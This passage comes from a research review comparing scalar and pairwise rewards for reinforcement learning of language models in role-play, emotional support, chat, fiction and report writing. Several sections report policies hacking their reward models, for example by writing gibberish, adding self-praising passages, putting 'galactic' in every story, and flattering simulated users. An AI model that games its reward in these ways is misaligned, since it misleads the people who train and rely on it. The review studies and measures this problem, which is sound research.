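Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy repetitive. Each update raises the probability of replies that earned a high reward, so the next group contains more of them, and eventually the policy writes nearly the same thing every time. This may not matter much in mathematics, but role-play users will notice it when they ask for another version of a reply or return to a similar scene later. On the 3B model, GRPO reduced the average number of clusters from 3.28 to 1.98, so the replies to a typical prompt expressed about two ideas.

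PPR-GDE lost less variety than GRPO. It produced 15% more clusters on the 3B model, 26% more on the 1.5B model and 47% more on the smallest, an average close to the 30% that Cao and colleagues report. All three models were still less varied than before training, keeping 58% to 74% of their original clusters.

The variety came from the bonus rather than from comparing replies. Pairwise rewards without the bonus gave slightly fewer clusters than GRPO. When Cao and colleagues raised the weight of the bonus from 0 to 1, the number of clusters rose steadily and style hardly changed. General quality fell from 2.81 without the bonus to 2.60 with the full method.

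The published examples suggest another drawback. In one, the model plays an emperor saying which behaviour people consider immoral. The three GRPO replies all begin with embezzling public property and deceiving one's family, and each is about 30 or 40 Chinese characters long. The three PPR-GDE replies are more varied, but they are roughly ten times as long, and one repeats a whole passage word for word. Longer replies have more room to differ, so the increase in clusters may be partly due to length.

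PPR-GDE's length rule cannot prevent this because it only compares the lengths of winning replies with one another. Three winning replies of 30, 30 and 40 characters have their rewards multiplied by 1, 1 and 0.75, and so do three of 300, 300 and 400 characters. If all the replies grow together, the penalty never increases. CPO's fixed limit on length is cruder but would catch replies that grow too long.

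CPO also beat GRPO on CharacterEval's diversity score with the 7B model (3.07 against 2.96) and with LLaMA, but fell slightly behind with the 14B model. That score measures how expressive a single reply is, so it can't be used to tell whether a model gives the same reply every time.

### Missing tests

Neither paper reports repeated training runs. CharacterEval has enough test examples that the choice of questions should affect scores only slightly, but two GRPO runs that differ only in their random seed might finish a few hundredths of a point apart. Many of the differences between CPO and GRPO are that small. Three or four runs per method would show whether these differences are larger than the variation between seeds.

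Cao and colleagues have no human evaluation and ask for one in their conclusion. It would be especially useful for their long replies, since readers might enjoy the emperor's speech once but find it tiresome by the fifth turn.

The policies were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters in one study and 3 billion in the other. A stronger policy writes replies that are closer in quality to one another, which should make scoring each reply separately less useful. But stronger judges can score more finely, so the advantage of comparison could grow or shrink with scale.

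Both methods judge one reply at a time. A reply that introduces a mysterious letter may seem more exciting than the alternatives but lead to a plot that goes nowhere ten turns later. Ye and colleagues list moving from single replies to multi-turn strategies as future work. Their 15-turn evaluation is a start, but many role-play conversations last much longer. PPR-GDE's multi-turn scores come from single replies to existing conversations.

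### Later studies that use scalar rewards

A later paper, *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization*, tested CPO as a rival method and found the opposite. It trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason about a character's feelings and aims before replying. On CoSER, a benchmark of acted scenes with established characters, the untrained model scored 41.31. Training with CPO raised the score only to 41.88, while training with GRPO on scalar scores from an LLM judge raised it to 45.82. CPO did worst on fidelity to the character, scoring 28.73, compared with 34.45 for GRPO and 37.42 for the untrained model.

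This result seriously challenges the claim that CPO generally beats GRPO, but it isn't a replication. The models wrote reasoning, inner thoughts and actions as well as dialogue, and the reward graded the reasoning too. Ye and colleagues designed CPO for short replies, with a judge that can easily consider 16 of them at once. A team that introduces its own method also has less reason to tune a competitor's. The judge in the GRPO runs went through a detailed list of criteria before giving each score, which may have made the separate scores better than those in the CPO study.

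The paper's own method, Role-Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO), keeps the scalar rewards and changes how the update spreads them over the tokens of a reply. Under GRPO, a stock phrase in a good reply gets as much credit as a line that only this character would say. RAPO runs the model with and without the character profile and measures how much the profile changes its uncertainty about the next token. In Marta's reply, "lamp" might depend heavily on the profile and "the" hardly at all. If the reply has a positive advantage, RAPO strengthens the update on tokens that depend on the profile. If the advantage is negative, RAPO weakens the update on those tokens, so that one poor reply doesn't make the model rely less on the profile.

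RAPO scored 47.74 on the same benchmark, almost two points above GRPO, and kept fidelity at the untrained model's level. It also beat GRPO on Qwen3-4B (47.87 against 45.42) and Llama-3.1-8B (44.55 against 43.32). A Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned on CoSER's dialogues scored higher still, at 49.03, without reinforcement learning, though it had the advantage of training data that resembled the test.

*MOA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different loss of information. Suppose a judge marks three replies as pass or fail on voice, knowledge and coherence, and each reply passes two but fails a different one. Their totals are equal, so GRPO treats them as equally good, and the policy can't learn which reply to imitate for which quality. A judge that picks an overall winner has the same problem, because it also has to combine the three qualities into one verdict. MOA therefore concentrates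 each update on whichever quality is improving fastest relative to its recent trend, and ignores replies that earn a high total but do badly on that quality.

With scalar scores from GPT-4o, MOA raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average on PersonaGym, a role-play benchmark scored out of five, from 4.58 to 4.75, while ordinary GRPO lowered it to 4.34. Most of MOA's advantage came from having the model reason first and adding sample replies from a stronger model to each group, which brought the score to 4.70. Its treatment of separate qualities added the last 0.05. Liao and colleagues say GRPO failed partly because the fine-tuned model's replies were too similar. If a group contains no good reply, ranking the replies better will not help much, and adding a few stronger examples may help more than using a more careful judge.

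Other teams rely less on a judge's taste. *CogDual* (2025) rewards reasoning that makes a reference reply more probable, and replies that are close to the reference in meaning. It reports an average improvement of up to 9.24% on CoSER. *Character-R1* (2026) also rewards overlap with a reference, adds checks that a program can carry out, and normalises the rewards separately for each character. *CRPO* (2026) separates the reward for the task from the reward for style and reports state-of-the-art results. Comparing replies with a reference gives a stable signal, but it can penalise a good reply that differs from the reference. If the reference for Marta were the line about counting ships, her remark about trimming the lamp would earn a low reward, although many readers would like it just as much.

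Developers still use comparative rewards. *HER* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B, more than twice the size of the largest policy in the CPO study, with a reward model aligned to human preferences. The published HER reward model is pairwise, so training a second Qwen3-32B on scalar scores from a model fitted to the same preference data would test the effect of comparison at scale, which role-play research has not yet done.

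## What do experiments in other dialogue and general chat show?

Language models can become much better at conversation when trained with scalar rewards alone, at least when a simulated user supplies the scores. The clearest example is *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-7B to give simulated users emotional support and raised its score on a test of such conversations from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100. No judge compared responses during training.

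### Emotion scores from a simulated user

Each simulated user is a language model, DeepSeek-V3, with a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, it infers how that person would feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the next message. A conversation lasts up to ten turns, and its reward is the final emotion score divided by 100.

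In the table, a conversation succeeds if the emotion score reaches the top of the scale and fails if it ends below 10. Some versions of the model wrote out their reasoning before each reply.

| Model | Emotional support | Succeeded | Failed | Everyday chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
| GRPO | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
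| PPO, reasoning first | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO, reasoning first | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o | 79.9 | 51% | 4% | 80.9 |

Two features of the set-up probably help the scalar reward. Each score comes from one simulated person whose goals stay the same throughout, so there are no groups of readers who disagree. The untrained model also did badly in most conversations, so some attempts could score far higher than others. This second advantage shrinks as the model improves. By the end of training, 42% of test conversations reached the top score, and the reward can't distinguish between them. A judge that compared those conversations might be more useful at that stage.

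Scores can also cluster at the low end. Wang, Ma and colleagues made a stricter simulated user that accepted 33% of the model's strategies instead of 52% and revealed less about its feelings. Training with this user lowered the reasoning model's score from 79.2 to 66.4 and the non-reasoning model's from 61.7 to 19.8. Both models also did worse when tested with the strict user. The researchers suggest that a reserved user gives too little feedback for a weak model to discover what works.

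The same kind of simulated user supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, so part of the gain may come from learning what DeepSeek-V3 scores highly when it plays the user. Praise became much more common during training, while advice stayed rare. That may suit someone who wants comfort, but a reward based on how the user feels can also encourage flattery. The emotion scores are judgements, since nobody can check whether a mood should score 60 or 70, although Wang, Ma and colleagues call them verifiable because the simulator gives reasons for each change.

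### A shared scale for similar users

*PB-GRPO* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained the same base model to work out what different users want. One simulated user is Yining, a design student whose father keeps comparing her with a more successful cousin. She wants someone to listen, and withdraws if the model offers advice. The policy receives her persona and the conversation, but has to infer what she wants. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, also receives a description of her hidden preference and of the behaviour that pleases or upsets her, and scores the conversation from 0 to 1.

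This gives a pointwise score a much clearer meaning than a mark out of five for "quality". The judge has the information to recognize that a list of practical tips is a poor response to Yining but a good one to a user who wants a plan.

PB-GRPO, short for preference-batched GRPO, changes only how training scales the scores. There are 128 training personas in 32 preference types, with four personas of each type. As in GRPO, the method subtracts the mean score of the conversations that start from the same persona and opening message. It then divides by a standard deviation pooled over a bucket of users with similar preferences:

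advantage = (score − mean for this user and opening) / (standard deviation within the bucket).

Suppose four conversations with Yining score 0.62, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.58, and four with a similar user score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. GRPO gives Yining's best and worst conversations advantages of +1.41 and −1.41, although their scores differ by only 0.04. Pooling the two users' scores changes these advantages to +0.13 and −0.13, while the other user's best and worst conversations get +1.89 and −1.89. Pooling therefore prevents tiny, possibly random differences from causing large updates. Comparative rewards are also supposed to solve this problem.

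On 100 new personas, PB-GRPO succeeded in 63.75% of conversations, ordinary GRPO in 54.63%, and REINFORCE++, which pools scores over the whole batch, in 38.5%. A conversation counted as a success if it scored above 0.7. The result suggests that some of GRPO's weakness on subjective tasks comes from how it scales scores, not from the use of scalar scores. The evidence is preliminary. Each method was run once, Claude Sonnet 4 acted as both user and judge, and Wang, Yin and colleagues did not check the scores against human judgements. They also did not try buckets of randomly chosen users, which would show whether similar preferences matter or whether any larger sample would help. With real users, a developer would first have to find out who has similar preferences.

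### Rewards that follow the user's needs

Other research on emotional support has mostly tried to improve what the reward measures. *MICA* (2026) represents a user's unmet needs as a point in three-dimensional space. The farther the point is from the origin, the more support the user still needs. A reward based on that distance could favour a poor reply to someone who already feels better over an excellent reply to someone in distress, so MICA rewards the reduction in distance since the previous turn. For example, a reply that moves one user from 8 to 5 earns 3, while a reply that leaves another user at 2 earns nothing.

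This is a comparison with the user's earlier state, not with another reply. The comparison makes no difference to GRPO within a group of replies to the same message, because they share a starting point and subtracting the group mean cancels it. It matters when training compares replies from different points in a conversation.

*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues against judging every turn by the same criteria, since a user may need reassurance first, then understanding, and practical guidance only later. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) also adjusts the balance between emotional and cognitive goals as the user's needs change. A judge with fixed criteria, whether pairwise or scalar, would keep preferring reassurance after the user has asked for a plan.

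In *PEER*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected pairwise preferences between replies and trained with GRPO and a reward model that evaluates both the reasoning and the final reply. They found that reinforcement learning can make repetitive replies more common, and they gave redundant replies less weight.

Comparison may help a judge choose suitable criteria. Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, trained a model on questions about what people feel, mean or prefer. Their method generates tests for each pair of answers and rewards the answer with the most support. For example, if one answer treats "Nice job" as praise and another as sarcasm, checking whether the speaker smiles may not settle the matter, so a test might check whether the tone contradicts the words. On PrefEval, a benchmark of user preferences, the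 trained model scored 75.38, against 56.45 for the best method that used general rubrics. On the other three benchmarks, it led the strongest rival by between one and five points. These benchmarks have labelled right answers, so the result may not carry over to conversations where several replies would be equally acceptable.

### Scalar and pairwise rewards from the same preferences

General chat provides a more direct test. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained a scalar reward model and a pairwise one on the same 40,500 human preferences, then used each to train Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO. The pairwise model wrote out its reasoning before choosing a response. The researchers turned its choices into rewards in several ways:

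| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Scalar score | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Probability of beating one reference response | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Number of wins within the group | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Number of wins against fixed responses | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| The same, with eight votes per comparison | 41.3 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

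AlpacaEval 2.0 and WildBench test open-ended chat, with an LLM judging the answers, and MATH-500 tests mathematics. These results are for policies that reason before answering and for reward models with 8 billion parameters.

Using the pairwise model's probability as the reward gave little or no advantage over the scalar score. Written reasoning leaves little spread in the probabilities, as it does in judges' scores, and they end up close to 0 or 1. Counting wins against fixed responses gives a more graded reward. With eight responses, the reward has nine possible values, from zero wins to eight.

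The ranking methods gained five to ten points over the scalar reward on both chat tests, which is good evidence that comparison can help outside role-play. But the pairwise model may have judged better because it also learned from written explanations of the preferences, which the scalar model did not see. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also did not run a control that converted the scalar model's scores into win counts. The improvement in mathematics suggests that the better reward was not specific to matters of taste.

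### Several dimensions of preference

In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) criticize scalar rewards for a different reason. They argue that quality has several dimensions, and that a policy trained on a single total score will exploit whichever dimension affects that score most. Their method, GPRL, uses the general preference model described earlier, which turns each response into a list of coordinates. GPRL treats each pair of coordinates as a separate dimension, and the main experiments use three dimensions. The model learns these dimensions from the preference data, so nobody chooses in advance what each one represents, such as accuracy or safety.

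For each dimension, GPRL computes how strongly the model prefers a response to every other response in the group and takes the average. It normalises these averages separately within each dimension, then adds them:

Âᵢ = Σ over dimensions l of λₗ · ( sₗ,ᵢ − meanₗ ) / stdₗ,

where sₗ,ᵢ is the average for response i on dimension l, and λₗ is the weight of that dimension. The method allows the weights to vary between prompts, but the main experiments started with all of them at 1.

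Normalising each dimension can reverse the order of the responses:

| Response | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 | Plain total | GPRL advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | +0.60 | −0.06 | −0.06 | +0.48 | −1.34 |
| X | +0.20 | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.16 | −0.45 |
| Y | −0.20 | +0.02 | +0.02 | −0.16 | +0.45 |
| Z | −0.60 | +0.06 | +0.06 | −0.48 | +1.34 |

W has the highest total because it does well on dimension 1, where the differences are largest. After normalisation, all three dimensions have the same spread, and Z comes first because it does best on two of them. The new ranking is an improvement if dimension 1 mostly reflects length, but if the small differences on the other dimensions are noise, GPRL has magnified that noise for the same reason that GRPO does.

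GPRL's preference model can represent preference cycles, but like the other group methods, GPRL gives each response one number before the update, so it doesn't preserve them.

During training, a drift monitor checks whether one dimension is becoming dominant. It records each dimension's share of the variation between responses and uses the KL divergence to measure how far the shares have moved from their starting values. Suppose the three shares start equal and later become 70%, 20% and 10%. The drift is then 0.30, which is above the threshold of 0.2. A controller therefore lowers the weight of the dominant dimension to 0.54, raises that of the smallest to 1.44, and leaves the other almost unchanged at 1.02. It also increases the penalty for moving away from the reference model by half. Once the drift falls below the threshold, these settings gradually return to normal.

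### GPRL's results

Umer and colleagues started every method from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained the Bradley-Terry and general preference models on the same data. The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2.0 with 8-billion-parameter reward models. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's tendency to prefer longer answers. SPPO and GPO are older methods that train in rounds, with a new batch of responses from the policy in each round.

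| Method | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Bradley-Terry | 42.55% | 40.92% | 1,948 |
| SPPO | General preference | 39.45% | 41.64% | 2,385 |
| GPO | Bradley-Terry | 40.37% | 38.56% | 1,969 |
| GPO | General preference | 38.98% | 41.54% | 3,249 |
| GRPO | Bradley-Terry | 41.92% | 40.51% | 1,893 |
| GPRL | General preference | 56.51% | 48.33% | 1,600 |

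GPRL beat GRPO by 14.6 points on length-controlled win rate and 7.8 points on plain win rate. With SPPO and GPO, however, the general preference model had a slightly higher plain win rate than Bradley-Terry but a lower length-controlled one, and the policies wrote much longer answers. Experiments with smaller reward models showed the same pattern. A richer preference model is therefore not enough by itself, and can even push the policy further toward wordiness.

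GPRL also beat GRPO on MT-Bench (8.33 against 7.69) and WildBench (37.98 against 35.41). Its lead on Arena-Hard v2, 1.3% against 0.8%, is two or three wins in 500 prompts. Some of the largest gains were in coding and mathematics. The advantage over other methods may be smaller with a stronger starting model. GPRL beat SimPO, a variant of DPO, by 11.8 points on Llama-3-8B, but its 74.31% on Gemma-2-9B was only about two points above SimPO's published result.

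### Comparison, dimensions or the controller?

Umer and colleagues also trained versions of GPRL with parts changed or removed:

| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with Bradley-Terry | 41.92% | 1,893 |
| GPRL, one dimension | 44.21% | 1,738 |
| GPRL, two dimensions | 51.86% | 1,671 |
| GPRL, three dimensions | 56.51% | 1,600 |
| Three dimensions, shared normalisation | 52.34% | 2,104 |
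| Three dimensions, no controller | 52.84% | 1,742 |

Comparison by itself explains little of the 14.6-point lead over GRPO. Its effect can be measured separately because the controller can't act when there is only one dimension, which always accounts for all the variation. Replacing the Bradley-Terry score with a comparison on one dimension adds 2.3 points, two more dimensions add 8.6, and the controller adds 3.7. An appendix gives GRPO's result as 43.18%, which would reduce the contribution of comparison to one point.

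In the version with shared normalisation, a response's averages on all three dimensions are divided by the same number, so its advantage is proportional to their plain total, apart from any reweighting by the controller. Each response in effect gets a single score, yet this version still reached 52.34%, about eight points above the one-dimension version. Much of the benefit of extra dimensions may therefore come from the preference model judging responses better when it has more coordinates. Normalising the dimensions separately adds another four points and keeps answers short.

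Adding dimensions also makes the advantages larger. If three normalised dimensions are unrelated, their sum has a standard deviation of about 1.7 instead of 1, so the penalty for drifting from the reference model has less influence. Rescaling the sum would show whether this contributes to the gain.

The controller mainly prevents the win rate from falling later in training. Without it, the win rate reached 55.92% after two passes through the data, then fell to 52.84% after three and 47.82% after five. With it, the win rate was 53.96% after two passes and stayed between 56% and 57% from the third to the fifth. If training stopped at its best result, leaving out the controller would lower the win rate by less than one percentage point. GRPO also peaked before the third pass, so its 41.92% is not its best result.

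Without the controller, the reported drift was only 0.11 after three passes, below the threshold at which the controller would intervene. Unless drift was higher earlier in training, the controller could not have caused the 3.7-point difference. Umer and colleagues report no repeated runs, so some of that difference may be due to chance.

### What developers report using

Several developers' technical reports describe using pairwise judgements for open-ended tasks. These reports include ByteDance's *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), and *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), which covers a model from the online retailer Shopee.

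| Report | What the reward model compares | Reward or output |
|---|---|---|
| *Seed1.5-Thinking* | Two responses | Probability of a "YES" or "NO" verdict |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | Two responses | A helpfulness score for each and a ranking score |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | Every pair of responses to a prompt | Combined scores, adjusted to favour concise answers |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | A response and a fixed reference | A pairwise judgement |
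| *Each Prompt Matters* | A response and a reference answer, if there is one | 1 if the response is at least as good, otherwise 0 |

Their reasons are mostly practical. ByteDance found that pairwise rewards made training on a mix of subjective and checkable tasks more stable, and suggests that they produce fewer extreme scores. NVIDIA cites research in which reward models that write out their judgements generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and are harder to exploit. That research supports written reasoning at least as much as it supports pairwise comparison, since a model can also reason about a single response.

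Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares reward formats for open-ended chat. In its chosen format, the judge compares the policy's answer with a fixed answer from another model and picks one of five levels, from strongly worse to strongly better. Reflection AI found that this worked better than pointwise scores or preference probabilities. The pointwise scores for a group covered only about a quarter of the available range, and the preference probabilities were often close to the maximum even when the answers hardly differed. The report does not give separate results for policies trained on each format.

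Every answer in a group appears in the same position relative to the fixed answer. If the judge favours that position by a constant amount, the effect cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean, so each pair needs judging only once. A strong bias could still push several answers to the top level and make them tie. The fixed answer also has to be good enough. When it came from a mid-sized model, the policy beat it too consistently by the end of training for the reward to be useful.

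Pairwise comparison did not prevent reward hacking. In the first version of the training, the policy improved, then collapsed as it learned to exploit the reward model. Reflection AI switched to stronger judges and better fixed answers, penalised length, and added checks for habits such as unnecessary follow-up questions. Human raters preferred the resulting model to GLM-5.2, a rival open-weight model, 56.3% of the time, and the automatic judge had predicted 56.5%.

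Reflection AI also had people rate answers on separate qualities such as clarity, tone and focus. The ratings mostly rose and fell together, and a single underlying factor had a correlation of 0.95 with overall preference, which the company says matches Bradley-Terry's assumptions. Pairwise verdicts gave a better training signal even though one score could represent people's average preferences quite well. However, the labels may understate disagreement, because each averaged only the three of five annotators who agreed most. People's priorities also changed as the model improved. Coverage mattered most in early, weaker answers, but focus became more important later, so Reflection AI collected new human judgements every two weeks to keep its judge up to date.

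## Does the advantage hold in creative writing and long reports?

Models trained on comparisons have usually beaten models trained on separate scores in creative writing and long reports too. But most of these experiments also changed something else, such as the accuracy of the judge or the training algorithm. Studies with tighter controls still found an advantage, but it was less consistent, and in one of them a scalar method did as well as comparing every pair.

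### Writing-Zero's less accurate judge

In the study that introduced BRPO, the random-reference method, Jia and colleagues trained two writing models from Qwen3-32B-Base. They trained one using GRPO with a scalar reward model and the other, called Writing-Zero, using BRPO with a pairwise judge that writes a critique before scoring both responses. They then repeated both methods starting from an in-house model that had already been trained on demonstrations.

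The team trained the scalar model on all 200,000 pairs in an in-house preference collection, 30,000 of which concerned writing. It trained the pairwise judge on about 10,000 writing pairs from the same collection, chosen with the help of the scalar model's scores. The judge's training also ended early. The method discards any pair that the judge always gets right or always gets wrong, and by the later stages this removed more than 95% of the pairs.

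The pairwise judge was less accurate than the scalar model. It picked the preferred response in 57.5% of 1,036 pairs of essays, workplace copy and literary pieces, while the scalar model picked it in 64.7%. On 831 pairs of everyday messages, the pairwise judge was right 54.8% of the time and the scalar model 62.8%.

| Starting model | Reward | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base | None | 6.89 | 1.23 |
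| | Scalar, GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| | Pairwise, BRPO | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| In-house model | None | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| | Scalar, GRPO | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| | Pairwise, BRPO | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The scalar policies lead on WritingBench, a public benchmark, and the pairwise policies lead on the in-house test of 211 requests. Jia and colleagues discount the highest WritingBench score in the table, 8.87, because the scalar policy that received it had started producing gibberish early in training and much of its output was unreadable. That makes WritingBench a poor way to compare rewards. The same policy scored low on the in-house test, where Writing-Zero's scores rose higher during training and were more stable. The in-house scorer is itself a scalar reward model, trained on human judgements of earlier responses to the same 211 requests, so a scalar model with the right training data can evidently detect the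 failure.

The comparison is fairer with the in-house starting model, because neither policy trained from it collapsed. People compared 166 pairs of responses from these two policies. They preferred the pairwise policy's response 28 times and the scalar policy's 18 times, and saw no clear difference in the other 120 cases. If people had no overall preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time. The pairwise policy beat the starting model 47 to 13, so reinforcement learning clearly helped.

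The evidence on reward hacking is stronger. Writing models trained with reinforcement learning often add a passage explaining how well their response meets the request, whether or not it does. On an internal creative writing test, these explanations took up 22% of the average response from the scalar policy trained from the base model and 4% from Writing-Zero. The scalar policy's responses were also 45% longer. Even before reinforcement learning, the in-house model's responses contained more of this explanation than Writing-Zero's.

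The less accurate judge produced the better policy. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs does not measure how a judge handles the gibberish and self-praise that a policy learns to produce later in training, and writing a critique may help the judge detect them. BRPO's fixed advantages of +1 and −1 also limit the gain from inflated scores, as ranking does. Jia and colleagues changed the format of the judgement, the written reasoning, the judge's training data and the algorithm at once, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Running BRPO with the scalar model's scores, and giving +1 to any response that outscores the reference, would have tested whether the fixed advantages explain the result.

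### One theme for every story

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) show how a scalar reward can go wrong in fiction even when the text stays readable. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to write short stories for 12,414 prompts, with rewards from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to people's preferences between stories. The reward rose steadily for 200 steps, but the policy's score on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, an outside benchmark, peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost all of the policy's stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

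Their remedy, Dynalize, keeps the scalar reward and adds penalties as training goes on. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It adds a description of any new habit to a list, and a smaller model checks every later response against the current list. Each habit found lowers the response's reward by half a point. With these penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5, although the reward model's scores were lower than without them.

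In a second task, the policy wrote replies as a clinical counsellor. Without penalties, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Retraining the reward model on the habits that Dynalize had found did not prevent reward hacking.

Baldo and colleagues did not train a policy on pairwise rewards, so we don't know whether comparison would have done better. It might have missed the galactic stories too. A judge given two stories for one prompt can't detect that the policy has written the same kind of story for every other prompt, and once every story in a group shares the theme, no ranking within the group can discourage it. By contrast, the model that proposes Dynalize's penalties is given responses to 16 prompts at a time, and it can add a habit to the list only if the habit appears in responses to at least two of them.

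### Human readers and a weak scalar rival

In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) report the clearest human preference for pairwise training. They trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to continue stories from an outline, character profiles and the plot so far. Their pairwise judge writes an analysis of two continuations and then chooses one. As in BRPO, it compares each continuation with a random member of the group.

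Annotators compared the resulting stories with those of several other models. The most informative comparison was between two policies trained the same way except for the reward model. The policy trained with the pairwise judge beat the one trained with a Bradley-Terry model 62.7% of the time.

However, the pairwise judge was much more accurate than the scalar Bradley-Terry model. On 500 test pairs, the pairwise judge agreed with professional screenwriters about the better continuation 68.3% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model agreed only 54.1% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. A policy trained on nearly random rewards should lose to one trained on moderately good rewards, whether the rewards are pairwise or scalar. An accuracy of 54% is also not typical of scalar models for fiction. *UniCreative* reports that the best discriminative models reach about 78% on LitBench,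 a collection of preferences between stories, which is only slightly below the 80.7% of its own pairwise judge.

*UniCreative* did not train a policy on scalar scores, so its argument for pairwise comparison over scalar scoring remains untested. Its policies still improved. The 8-billion-parameter model's WritingBench score rose from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100, and the share of its short Chinese greetings rated excellent rose from 68.0% to 93.6%. But the pairwise judgement was only one part of the reward. Including a plan for a short piece, or omitting one for a long piece, lowered the reward by five points, while winning a comparison instead of losing it raised the reward by four. Much of the improvement in greetings may have come from the model no longer planning them. *UniCreative* also needed a length penalty, because policies tended to make long pieces too short and short pieces too long.

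### One judge, several ways to compute the reward

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, removed most of these differences. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search the web and write long research reports, sampling eight reports per prompt. In every run, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the reports using the same five to seven criteria per prompt, which GPT-4o had written in advance. The runs differed only in how they turned these judgements into rewards.

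In the simplest method, the judge gave each report a single mark from 0 to 10. In the rubric method, the judge marked each criterion separately, and the marks were averaged with more weight on the important criteria. In the all-pairs method, the judge compared every pair of reports, and each report's reward was its win rate.

The tournament method shuffles the eight reports and splits them into pairs. The winner of each pair earns a point and advances to the next round, until one report is left. The method can repeat the whole tournament with new draws and add up the points. It then rescales the totals so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. In another version, the judge reads four reports at once and advances two.

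Yang and colleagues tested the policies on Deep Research Bench, with the training judge also marking the test:

| Reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | – |
| Single score | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Single score, no division by the standard deviation | 36.0 | 37.4 |
| Rubric | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Rubric, no division | 37.0 | 37.5 |
| Rubric, each criterion normalised separately (GDPO) | 40.6 | 50.7 |
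| All pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournament, average of ten settings | 47.1 | 51.8 |
| Tournament, lowest to highest | 41.2–52.3 | 46.0–55.1 |

Comparing all pairs of reports beat the single score and the ordinary rubric at both points in training, by a wide margin after two epochs. By then, the rubric method that normalises each criterion separately had caught up with pairwise comparison, even though its judge scored each report on its own.

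Yang and colleagues emphasise the best tournament settings, which scored higher than every other method. But the results depend on the settings in ways that are hard to explain. With pairs of reports, running the tournament three times per prompt gave 52.3 after one epoch, and running it four times gave 46.3. After two epochs the order had reversed, with 47.8 for three and 55.0 for four. Yang and colleagues suggest that different designs suit different stages of training. The reversal could also be due to chance, since they trained each setting only once and an extra tournament should normally make the ranking more accurate. The ten second-epoch scores have a standard deviation of about three points. If all ten settings were equally good, luck alone would typically put the best one four or five points above their average. That average is only about one point higher than the scores for the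 all-pairs method and GDPO.

The results do not suggest that a very fine ranking is necessary. When the tournament used groups of four and ran once, the judge made three decisions per prompt. Two reports earned two points, two earned one and the other four earned none. The policy trained this way scored 53.1 after two epochs, against 50.6 for the all-pairs method, which used 28 comparisons per prompt.

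To check whether the policies had only learned to score well with the training judge, Yang and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-30B, score the first-epoch policies. The tournament policies scored between 38.6 and 43.1, the all-pairs policy 35.5, GDPO 33.5 and the single-score policy 30.5. The rubric policy scored 24.2, although the training judge had ranked it above every other scalar policy. Comparison therefore had an advantage after one epoch, according to two LLM judges. Qwen3-30B did not score the second-epoch policies, so the evidence for the tie between GDPO and the all-pairs method comes from the training judge alone.

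The advantage was smaller on HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark. Scalar policies scored between 48.2 and 50.6, the all-pairs policy scored 51.7, and the pairs version of the tournament scored between 51.1 and 52.5.

Comparison also took far longer. A single pairwise tournament among eight reports needs seven calls to the judge, one fewer than scoring each report separately, but training took about 60 hours, compared with an average of 11 for the scalar methods. The all-pairs method took 89 hours. Each round of a tournament must wait for the previous one, and each call contains at least two long reports. Yang and colleagues gave every method the same number of training steps rather than the same amount of time, so a developer with a fixed number of hours could have used the difference for longer scalar training or repeated scoring.

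### Why normalisation matters

When a response has several rewards, ordinary GRPO adds them up and normalises the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward within the group before adding them, as GPRL does with its dimensions of preference. GDPO then rescales the sums over the whole batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

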